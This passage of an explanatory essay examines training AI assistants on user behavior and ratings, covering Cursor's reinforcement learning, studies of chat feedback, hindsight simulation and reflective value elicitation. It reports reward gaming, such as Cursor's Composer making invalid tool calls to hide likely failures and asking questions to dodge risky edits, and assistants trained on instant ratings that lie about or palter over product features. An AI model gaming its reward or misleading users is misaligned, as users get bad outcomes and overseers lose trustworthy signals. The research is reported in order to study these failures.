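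Other studies are more favorable. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, both after one conversation and over a week, mainly because people felt heard. It helped more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, students who used a companion designed for wellness improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who did not get the app. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit in their trial, perhaps because their model had no therapeutic purpose and they mainly compared warm and cold versions of one AI, whereas the student study compared having an app with not having it.

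The same review describes a less favorable comparison, in which daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen person. The comparison was not quite equal, because the people in the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

Much of the disagreement may arise because the studies compare AI with different things. An AI companion can be better than an evening of videos and worse than an evening with a friend, and people who give up AI may spend some of the time with others. In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues use W for the value of what the user could have done elsewhere. Ratings, session lengths and return visits don't measure W, and neither does an A/B test of two versions, because both groups use the AI. To measure it, a company would have to pay a random group of users to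 stop using the AI for a few weeks and then ask them how they had been.

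## Coding assistants: when behavior is closer to the outcome

Researchers studying companionship and advice had to rely on questionnaires, because a conversation about a quarrel produces nothing that anyone can test. A coding assistant produces code that the programmer runs and then keeps, edits or deletes, and the assistant's developer can record that choice. These records are behavioral signals, the kind of evidence that critics of recommenders distrust, but for code they may be more informative than a thumbs-up.

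Anysphere, the company that makes the code editor Cursor, trains two of the editor's models on such records and has explained how in some detail. The figures below are the company's own claims, and no outsider has checked them.

### A reward for accepted suggestions

Cursor's Tab model predicts the programmer's next change to the code. If the programmer likes the suggestion, he presses the Tab key to accept it. Otherwise he types on. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day and gives a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

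0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore earns the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training method requires reactions to the current version of the model, because each update changes its suggestions. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects reactions, and updates the model again. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours.

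The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 250. The new one would make 790, and they would accept about 253. They would get about the same amount of help, with 537 unwanted suggestions instead of 750. Training on behavior made the product less active here because the reward included a penalty for unwanted suggestions. Chai's continuation rule had no penalty for time that a user later regretted.

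Cursor may not have needed user reactions to get this result. GitHub trains the model behind edit suggestions in Copilot, a rival product, using reward scores from a large reasoning model that applies written criteria. It uses acceptance rates only in A/B tests. Its November release showed 24.5 percent fewer suggestions, with a 26.5 percent higher acceptance rate, close to Cursor's figures.

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally tuned Copilot for the highest acceptance rate possible, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many of the accepted characters the programmer keeps.

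The 25 percent threshold in Jain's example is a judgment about how many interruptions a useful suggestion is worth, and programmers differ on this. Some told GitHub that its model was too eager, while others wanted suggestions immediately and continuously. GitHub's settings give users some control over this, but Cursor's reward averages over everyone who presses the key.

### Training an agent on real work

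Composer, Cursor's agent, carries out whole tasks, reading and editing files and running commands while the programmer supervises. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Because the person directing the agent is harder to simulate than a computer, Cursor also trains on the reactions of real users.

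Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' work with the current version. Cursor turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model and checks it for new faults, partly with tests built from its own engineers' sessions. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues don't list the signals or their weights, though they say part of the reward comes from the edits the model makes.

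In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that persisted in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13 percent, and waiting time fell by 10.3 percent. The post gives no margins of error or starting rates. If the first figure is a relative change and, for example, 80 of every 100 edits persisted before, about 82 would persist afterward. The improvement is modest, and faster responses could explain part of the fall in complaints.

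Jackson and colleagues also report two ways Composer gamed its reward. Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, so the failure never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

The other trick was to ask the user a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit, because Composer could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Under a reward like Tab's, an edit with a 20 percent chance of success would have an expected reward of −0.05, so a question that scored 0 would be the better choice. A score of 0 for doing nothing is sensible for Tab, whose user can keep typing, but it's a mistake for an agent whose user has asked for work. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed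 the reward to prevent a steep drop in the rate of editing.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users, because people trying to get things done are "less forgiving" than a simulated test. Neither example supports this very well. The broken calls kept the failure out of the data, so users' displeasure never counted. Users who got questions instead of code evidently did not lower the score enough to stop the assistant from asking them. A change that made the code slightly worse but did not show up on any chart would also be harder to catch than a falling edit rate.

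Reward gaming also happens without user feedback. Cursor found it in Composer 2.5 when the reward came from automated tests on synthetic tasks, and an early version of GitHub's completion model padded its code with comments.

### Why keeping code says more than staying in a conversation

Two programmers who keep the same piece of code are less likely than Neil Hunt's two Netflix subscribers to differ in how much they benefited. Each programmer had a task before opening the editor, and the code either helps with it or doesn't. Some errors stop the program from running, and tests or crashes expose others.

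A programmer also has a reason to choose carefully, because a bad suggestion takes a second to delete but may take an evening to fix if he keeps it.

Users can still press Tab to accept a suggestion as thoughtlessly as they let the next video play. Measuring how much of the code they keep is less vulnerable to this problem. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes Cursor's Keep Rate, the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Cursor uses it in A/B tests of the harness, the software that supplies a model with tools and information. A low rate suggests that users had to repair the agent's work or ask it to try again.

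### What a kept edit can hide

Users usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. If a fault in the edit surfaces three weeks later, Cursor could already have released about 100 newer versions without knowing about it. Measuring the Keep Rate over long intervals would catch some late repairs, but Heule and Katz don't say how long Cursor's intervals are.

Some flaws in an assistant's code may never lead anyone to delete it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. In the first month after adoption, the projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from software that scans code for likely problems rose by 30 percent, and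 the code's complexity rose by 41 percent. Both increases lasted, and further analysis suggested that they slowed later work.

Warnings are not the same as bugs, and this kind of comparison can't rule out every other difference between the projects. The study also predates Cursor's account of training Composer on user reactions, so it does not test that training. But the complexity was in code that the projects had kept, so a program can have a high Keep Rate and still become steadily harder to change.

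People also keep code they haven't read. A Tab suggestion is often short enough to read at a glance, while an agent may change dozens of files. He and colleagues mention less careful review as a possible effect of such agents, but did not measure it. They cite a study of 567 proposed changes written with Anthropic's Claude Code, of which projects accepted 83.8 percent. That acceptance rate doesn't measure how closely anyone reviewed the changes. People don't remove faults they haven't noticed, so an assistant could raise its Keep Rate by winning more trust than it deserves. An agent could also raise it by making an error message disappear without solving the problem, much as the simulated booking assistant hid its failed calls.

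Acceptance depends on the person as well as the code. Cursor found that junior developers were more likely to accept code from Tab, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents. This may be because seniors give agents clearer instructions or because juniors are less able to spot a bad suggestion, and the acceptance rates fit either explanation.

These measures also wouldn't detect a loss of skill. A programmer who always lets the assistant write his database queries may forget how to write one, yet every query he accepts would count as a success. He may not mind, but a trainee who took the job to learn might, and their records would look the same. The critique's second claim, about habits that users want to change, could therefore apply even to an assistant whose code always works.

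### Follow-up messages as feedback

Cursor also uses a language model to read what the programmer types next. Heule and Katz call moving on to the next feature a strong sign of success, and pasting in a stack trace (the report a program prints when it crashes) a reliable sign of failure. A stack trace is unusually good evidence because the computer produces it and the user only passes it on. In other conversations, the assistant's developer has to rely on the user's own reaction.

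Such reactions are common. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 conversations from a public collection in which people tried out various chatbots. They found feedback in 77 of them, with 101 cases in all:

| What the user did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for clarification | 24 |
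| Pointed out an error and explained it | 18 |
| Pointed out an error without explaining it | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the assistant | 9 |

Complaints probably outnumber thanks because a correction can get the user a better answer, while thanks gain him nothing.

Finding feedback automatically is harder. The researchers' software flagged 134 passages, but only 58 matched the human annotations, and it missed 43 others that people had annotated. They still trained three models on about 8,000 answers that seemed to have earned praise. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to those of the untrained versions in 69 to 81.5 percent of comparisons, but the untrained versions had not been trained to chat. When the researchers trained the largest model on randomly chosen conversations instead, GPT-4 preferred it to the untrained version 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent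 for the model trained on praised answers. Most of the benefit seems to have come from training on conversations, whether or not the answers had earned praise.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, are more skeptical. They labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. Praise was a doubtful signal, because requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average and some users had praised a model for complying with a harmful request it should have refused.

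Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or starting from scratch, and trained smaller models on the results. For one of these models and one set of conversations, training on the rewrites that used complaints instead of those from scratch raised the score on a test of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86. On a test of longer, harder questions, it lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 the model had scored before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess at unstated wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions.

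In their 2026 reply, Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the language models used as judges. They tested revisions using complaints from real conversations. A large model fixed the problem 89 percent of the time when it saw the complaint and 70 percent when it didn't. A small model did so 53 and 26 percent of the time, respectively. When only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision in just 34 percent of the large model's cases and 54 percent of the small model's.

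This is a serious objection to Liu and colleagues' results, which also relied on automated judges. But it does not settle whether complaints are good training data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the model revise each answer using the complaint about it, but did not train a model on the complaints. Their scoring of which problems were fixed also agreed poorly with human annotators on the real conversations, though it agreed well on answers the researchers had deliberately damaged.

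Telling a model how to correct a damaged answer raised its success rate by 9 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. Telling it only that the answer was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, raised the rate by 3 to 10 points.

Even an accurate complaint may not apply to other people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. Other people who ask for a pasta recipe may not want a vegan one. A language model classified only 47.9 percent of the complaints as ones that should affect answers to everyone with the same question. The rest could help an assistant serve the person who complained, but they would mislead a developer who trained the default model on them.

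### When behavior is a fair proxy

The coding cases suggest five conditions under which a company can reasonably treat behavior as evidence that an assistant helped:

1. The user has a goal of his own, which the assistant cannot easily alter.
2. Something other than the user's impression tests the result before the company records the signal.
3. The user bears the cost of a bad result and can easily reject it.
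4. The signal concerns a particular piece of work instead of time spent or visits made.
5. The assistant cannot raise its score by avoiding the task or hiding a failure.

Short code completions come close to meeting all five conditions. Chai's retries met the fourth condition better than conversation length did. The table shows how the conditions apply to some ordinary uses of an assistant.

| Use | How the user could check the result | What might go wrong unnoticed |
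|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula | Compare it with a few known totals | A plausible wrong total |
| Rewording his own email | He knows what he meant | How the recipient takes it |
| Translation into a language he can't read | He can't, without help | Almost any error |
| School essay | The teacher's mark, days later | The student learned nothing |
| Explanation of lab results | Perhaps by asking a doctor | False reassurance |
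| Advice about a quarrel | The other person's reaction, later | The other person's side of it |
| Companionship | No clear test | Less time with friends |

The formula and the email are the best candidates. A user can keep a translation, but he would keep a bad one just as readily. The essay meets several conditions if the student's goal is to hand something in but fails if the goal is to learn, so whether the same act is a fair signal can depend on the student's goal. Advice and companionship fail nearly all the conditions, and they are the uses with the most flattery and attachment in the evidence from earlier sections.

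A company must also be able to see what happens to the result. Cursor can, because the code stays in its editor. Someone who gets a formula from a general chatbot usually copies it into another program, so the chatbot's developer sees only that the conversation stopped. If the developer counts that as success, it will often be right about formulas, but it will also count a success when someone asks about worrying lab results, gets false reassurance and closes the app.

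## Rating an answer after its consequences: hindsight simulation

Someone who gets false reassurance about his lab results may give the answer a thumbs-up that evening and wish a month later that he hadn't. A rating given after that month would be better to train on, but a company would have to wait for it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose using reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation to approximate the later rating without the wait. A language model simulates what happens when the user acts on the advice, and an evaluator rates the advice only after seeing the simulated outcome.

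### A rating that contains a forecast

The value of advice depends mostly on what happens when someone follows it. A person who rates advice as soon as he receives it has to guess how things will turn out, and much of what he knows comes from the assistant he is rating. The assistant can therefore raise its rating either by giving better advice or by making him more optimistic. Liang and colleagues found that the assistant often made people more optimistic by inventing or exaggerating good points and leaving out bad ones.

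The main example is an online shop. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, which gives a very sharp picture, but only the assistant can see the specifications. None of the three televisions has 8K. An assistant trained on immediate ratings claims that two do, while one trained with hindsight says that none does. The customer who believes the false claim gives it a sincere rating, like the simulated user who thought he had a table at the rooftop restaurant.

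Liang and colleagues score the customer's decision with a measure they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a product with the feature scores the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid. If the customer needs 8K and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and the other 0.77.

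The paper then defines two ways to value a conversation. Let s stand for the facts, such as which televisions have 8K, and z for the user's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the utility he can expect if the facts are s and he acts as someone in that state of mind would. For a list of possible facts, the definitions amount to

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) · EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) · EU(s, z).

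Here b(s | z) is the probability the user assigns to each set of facts after talking to the assistant, and P(s) is the probability a simulator assigns to it without reading the conversation. The assistant's words affect what the user does in both the foresight and hindsight values, but they affect how well he expects it to go only in the foresight value.

Suppose the assistant's false claim leaves the customer 95 percent sure that the cheapest television has 8K, and the simulator knows that it doesn't.

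| Answer | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This one has 8K" (false) | Buys it | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | −1 |
| "None of them has 8K" (true) | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on the foresight value rewards the lie, while training on the hindsight value rewards the truth. The simulator doesn't have to be perfect. If it gave the television a 20 percent chance of having 8K, the lie would score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, still lower than the truth.

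### How the simulation works

Liang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B to play the customer, simulate the outcomes and act as evaluator. The assistants they trained were two much smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The procedure has five steps:

1. The customer, who has a fixed requirement, talks to the assistants of two different stores.
2. He chooses one of the three products or buys nothing.
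3. The simulator works out the consequence, for example whether the television he bought has 8K.
4. The evaluator considers the conversations and their consequences, and picks the store with the more satisfactory service.
5. Training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

Training on immediate feedback leaves out the third step. The hindsight can be partial or complete. With partial hindsight, the evaluator gets limited information, much as a real buyer learns about the product he took home. With complete, or "oracle", hindsight, the evaluator gets all the information.

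Some consequences take longer to appear than a missing feature. Liang and colleagues prove that if each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward per step varies by at most R, then N steps of hindsight leave an error of at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ)

in the estimated difference between two assistants. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 9 points with no hindsight, about 3 after ten steps and 0.4 after thirty. An evaluator who sees far enough ahead will therefore judge almost as well as one who sees everything, provided that the outcomes he sees are accurate and his preferences stay the same.

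### Satisfaction rose while utility fell

The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants, and each option had a price and eight features. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons per setting and tested the assistants on 1,200 new cases.

The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B with partial hindsight. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) has the model write new answers and scores them with a reward model. Satisfaction is on a scale from −1 to 1.

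| Method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement, yet the ratings were almost perfect. Under the rating instructions, the lowest score was only for assistants that gave "misleading or incorrect information", but customers can't apply that rule to a claim they can't check.

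PPO also left customers worse off than DPO when the feedback was immediate, an example of how training that is better at raising a flawed score can do more damage.

Hindsight simulation made the average utility positive, but at 0.18 it was still far below the score for a perfect purchase. Satisfaction fell from about 4.9 to 3.8 on the original five-point scale. Some of this drop may be because customers had learned how their purchases turned out and were disappointed. When Llama-3-8B learned from immediate ratings, satisfaction and utility diverged in the same way for restaurants and courses. Hindsight simulation again improved utility.

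The effects extended somewhat beyond the training task. On one set of tests for false statements, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 44 percent before training, 43 percent after training on immediate shopping ratings, and 50 percent after training with hindsight. Scores on a measure of sycophancy barely changed.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a second study by much the same team, examined the assistants trained on immediate feedback more closely by controlling what information they had about the cheapest product. When the assistant had no information about the required feature, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9 percent of cases before training and 84.5 percent afterward. When it had information that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice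 answers. They concluded that training had mainly made the assistant stop reporting the facts faithfully, rather than confusing it about them.

Some of the harm came from paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became more common after training, and its estimated harm to the customer rose from 0.49 to 0.89 points of utility. This is a reason to judge advice by its outcome, because a filter for false statements would miss both paltering and the simulated advice about subtitles.

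### When people learned what they had bought

In a study with 200 online participants, Liang and colleagues compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked one of the assistants about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

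| Assistant's training | First rating (1–5) | Second rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so an A/B test based on them would have found no meaningful difference between the assistants. The returns showed a large difference. Sending back a product is a behavioral signal, and here it was more informative than an expressed one.

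Among people who used the assistant trained on hindsight, those who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to make better purchases. There was no significant correlation for the assistant trained on immediate ratings. Training on a rating can therefore destroy the connection that made it informative.

The study was small and artificial. Participants spent imaginary money on a requirement that someone else had set, and the task took about five minutes. They tested the finished assistants but did not supply the ratings used for training. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of stores, and the majority agreed with Llama-3.1-70B every time. This makes the simulated evaluator credible for shopping, but ten majority votes are little evidence about customers with unusual tastes.

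Liang and colleagues call training on immediate ratings "RLHF", although their evaluator, like a customer, can't see the specifications. An annotator with the product table could have caught the lie. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* draws the same distinction in its critique of an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and others, which Williams and colleagues cited. It reports that the experiment's findings did not hold up once the critics fixed problems in the setup, though they admit their evidence is not comprehensive. The shopping results are therefore better evidence about thumbs ratings than about ordinary RLHF.

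### When the simulator has to read the advice

The hindsight value protects the user because the assistant's words can't change the facts the simulator uses. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can be wrong, or even be the assistant's own model, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the user. In one test, they replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training. Its predictions were less accurate, but true utility after PPO was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large simulator.

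An assistant may be able to exploit the simulator's errors even when it can't influence them. Suppose the simulator wrongly treats every television from a certain brand as having 8K. The assistant's wording can't make that error worse, but an assistant that steers customers toward the brand will get better ratings. Training could teach it to do this without anyone intending it.

Shopping also makes it easy to keep the conversation out of the simulation, because the simulator only needs the customer's choice of product. But if the assistant drafts a message for the person who wants to confront his boss, the simulator has to read the draft to predict the boss's reaction. Training may then favor messages that persuade a language model, even if they wouldn't persuade a real boss. The simulator may also share the assistant's assumptions, such as that frankness is usually well received at work.

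Emotional and political questions are even harder. Kirk and colleagues needed a month and some 2,000 people to show that a warmer chatbot did not measurably improve well-being, so a simulator could hardly estimate the effect of one comforting conversation. If a user asks which party's tax plan would be better for the country, the simulated outcome is a contested political claim, and the rating would depend on the economic and moral views built into the simulator. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may miss complicated chains of cause and effect, and they suggest simulations that adapt to the person and the situation.

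### Outcomes the user never sees

One reported failure involves a customer who wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Two models have them, one for $950 and one for $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight recommends the $950 model and claims that it is the only suitable one. The customer buys it, finds that the racks adjust, and has no reason to complain. He doesn't find out that he paid $180 too much, because partial hindsight covers only the product he chose. Oracle hindsight would reveal the cheaper model, but people seldom get that information about their own decisions.

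Real delayed ratings have the same gap. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) followed people for a month after a single session with a chatbot designed to change how they thought about a breakup. Among the 173 who answered after a month, distress had fallen by 9.84 points in the chatbot group and 7.26 points in the control group. A user who felt better might have credited the chatbot with all of the improvement, although the control group's figure suggests that about three-quarters of it would have happened anyway. Consequences can be measured even in cases close to grief, but doing so requires a control group as well as users' later ratings.

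### Later ratings from real users

The workshop abstract of *RLHS* attributes the benefit of hindsight to "simply delaying human feedback", but the full method simulates the delay because exposing people to the real consequences of bad advice is costly and raises ethical problems. Waiting for real ratings, as OpenAI would have to do to keep its promise to weight long-term satisfaction, is also difficult because few users reply and models are updated often. A cheaper compromise would be to collect a modest number of real follow-up ratings and check whether the simulator predicts them.

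Some evidence about real users comes from conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, lead them to adopt Claude's moral verdicts, or let them hand over a personal decision. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

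Ratings fell well below average when the transcript indicated that the user had accepted Claude's moral judgment or acted on its advice against his own values. Typically, the user had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote. Some came back and told Claude, "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The method partly guarantees this result, because the software identified many of these cases by the regret users expressed. Anthropic also warns that people who rate conversations may not be typical users. Still, the lower ratings are what Liang and colleagues' diagnosis would predict, and they show that an ordinary thumbs button can record hindsight when someone returns to the same conversation.

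The exception was people who had adopted false beliefs and, in some cases, appeared to have acted on them. They continued to rate the conversations above average. In a summary of about 50 such cases, the consequences included lost money, damaged relationships and legal trouble, but most users still believed what Claude had confirmed. Waiting for the consequences before asking for a rating doesn't help if the answer has also changed how the user explains them. For example, a person who thinks his neighbors are conspiring against him can interpret each new quarrel as further proof.

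Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 prompts intended to provoke problematic answers, and used Anthropic's standard reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. This selection did not much change the share of problematic answers. The researchers recommend investigating training that takes long-term outcomes into account, but they did not try it.

### When the user's values are in question

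The definitions of foresight and hindsight value assume that the user has a single, fixed set of preferences. Hindsight corrects his forecast of how well an outcome will serve those preferences, but it has nothing to correct if he predicted the outcome accurately and part of him wanted it anyway. Neil Hunt's second Netflix subscriber knows that a weekend of television will leave his work undone. He might approve on Saturday night, regret it on Monday morning and do the same the next weekend. A company that uses delayed ratings must decide which of these moments counts, even if it simulates the ratings.

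The problem is worse if the assistant has changed what the user wants. Mateo, the simulated restaurant owner, might follow the advice that his wife should be more submissive, be pleased with the result, and so rate the advice highly in hindsight. Real users may also change over weeks of conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a study that assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal decisions with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers recorded what participants did with the advice, how much time they spent with others and how satisfying they found that time. If flattery makes other people's company less rewarding, as the title states, a user who looks back on an evening spent with the chatbot instead of a friend may sincerely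 believe he chose well.

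## Asking users what they want on reflection

In hindsight, a user knows how an answer turned out, but he still needs a standard for judging the outcome. A man who spends his evenings with a chatbot instead of his friends may know what he did but never have asked himself whether he wants to live that way. Ekstrand and Willemsen thought developers should ask users what they want. Researchers have since tried this with methods ranging from a one-line question about a tweet to a 15-minute interview, and Anthropic has included the idea of reflection in the rules it uses to train Claude.

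### Ranking tweets by whether people want them

The nearest evidence from recommender systems comes from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (2023), in which Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

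Users wanted the tweets chosen by the algorithm only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. By that measure, the algorithm would have counted as an improvement even for political tweets, where users preferred the recent ones.

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to simulate a different feed. They scored each person's roughly 20 tweets as 1 for a yes, 0 for indifference and −1 for a no, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. These tweets were less angry, sad and anxious than the algorithm's ten, and they made readers happier. They were also less partisan, and fewer expressed hostility toward a political group.

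The drawback is that the new feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on his opponents. It also contained fewer tweets from people he disagreed with. Suppose a Democrat's 20 tweets include four attacks on Republicans and four on Democrats. If he wants only the attacks on Republicans, the number of attacks falls from eight to four, all aimed at Republicans. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between this feed and the algorithm's in how people felt about either side after reading.

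Nobody used the new feed, and the pool was only 20 tweets, about half of them chosen for engagement. People might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. Answering the question also required no more reflection than giving a thumbs-up, but participants had to answer it for every tweet, so the results don't depend on which tweets provoked a reaction.

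One variant of the feed greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. When a person wanted several tweets equally, the researchers ranked those without hostility higher instead of choosing at random. The preference for less hostility was the researchers' own, but they applied it only where the user had no preference. A developer could likewise use a value of their own to choose between two assistant answers that a user would welcome equally.

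### Working out a standard in conversation

Asking for a yes or no assumes that people already know what they want. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) draws on research suggesting that people form preferences about unfamiliar things while thinking about them. The paper's system guides a person through that thinking and then builds a reward model for that person alone.

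In their first study, people decided what "respectful" meant for a character that collects apples on a small grid, where each of four characters owns a quarter of the land. The procedure has six steps:

1. The system sorts recorded episodes into groups of similar ones and shows the person a typical episode from each group.
2. The person explains whether each episode is respectful.
3. A language model, GPT-3.5, guesses which features he is relying on and suggests others.
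4. He says whether those features matter to him. If this changes his idea of respect, he goes through the episodes again.
5. The system asks him about the new episode it is least certain how to classify.
6. The language model uses the whole conversation to classify further episodes.

In the fifth step, the system calculates uncertainty as 1 minus the difference between the two probabilities. An episode with a 90 percent chance of being respectful and a 10 percent chance of being disrespectful scores 0.2, and one with even chances scores 1, so the system would ask about the second episode.

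A second study used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group of people or another. All participants came from the University of Waterloo. After the dialogue, they labeled 50 cases. Blair and colleagues then tested how well each method predicted labels it had not been given, a task on which guessing would score 50 percent.

| | Respect on the grid | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 9 |
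| Average length of the dialogue | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Accuracy with the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy with explained examples but no such dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| The same kind of network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue beat the neural networks only in the study about respect, where participants disagreed more. They used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair of participants relied on exactly the same set. Participants agreed more in the study about the car, where a network trained on plain labels was far more accurate than the dialogue.

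Blair and colleagues emphasize that their method needs few examples, four in the first study and six in the second. It looks less efficient when measured in time. At the speed participants worked, 30 labels would have taken about eight minutes in the first study and seven in the second, roughly half the time a dialogue took, or less.

The order of the steps also makes the gain hard to interpret. Participants labeled the test cases after reading the language model's suggestions about what to consider, and several said in interviews that these suggestions had changed their definition of respect. Someone who had never thought about garbage might start to care, because of the dialogue, whether the character clears it before picking apples. The reward model would then predict his labels better, partly because the dialogue had influenced them. A second group that labeled the cases without the dialogue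 would show how large this effect was.

The studies didn't involve chat assistants, and Blair and colleagues didn't train a character using the resulting reward models. A reward model with 68 percent accuracy misjudges about one case in three, and training for hearts and thumbs-up has shown that models readily exploit such errors.

### Which values are wiser

A company also needs a default for users who never take part in such a dialogue. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes a default that many people build together, called a moral graph.

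They define a value as something a person looks for in a choice because it matters in itself. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a close friend checks that it is open and suits an intimate conversation, but only intimacy is a value.

Their trial involved 500 people, representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider when answering. If the participant offered a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good the slogan protected, or about a time when they had acted on it. GPT-4 then summarized the participant's value on a card, which they could edit. One such value was to help the girl find wiser, more experienced people in her life.

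Participants then read three stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call a new value wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, perhaps because the new value captures what was important about the old one or balances it against other concerns. If a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers added an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

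To find the best value for a situation, they used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. Suppose 60 people judge value A wiser than B, and 20 judge D wiser than A. A simple count of votes puts A first. PageRank passes A's support on to D, because people who know A well may recognize a wiser value. In the abortion case, the most common value among women who had faced the decision was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose toward the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is encouraging, but it is only one value on one question.

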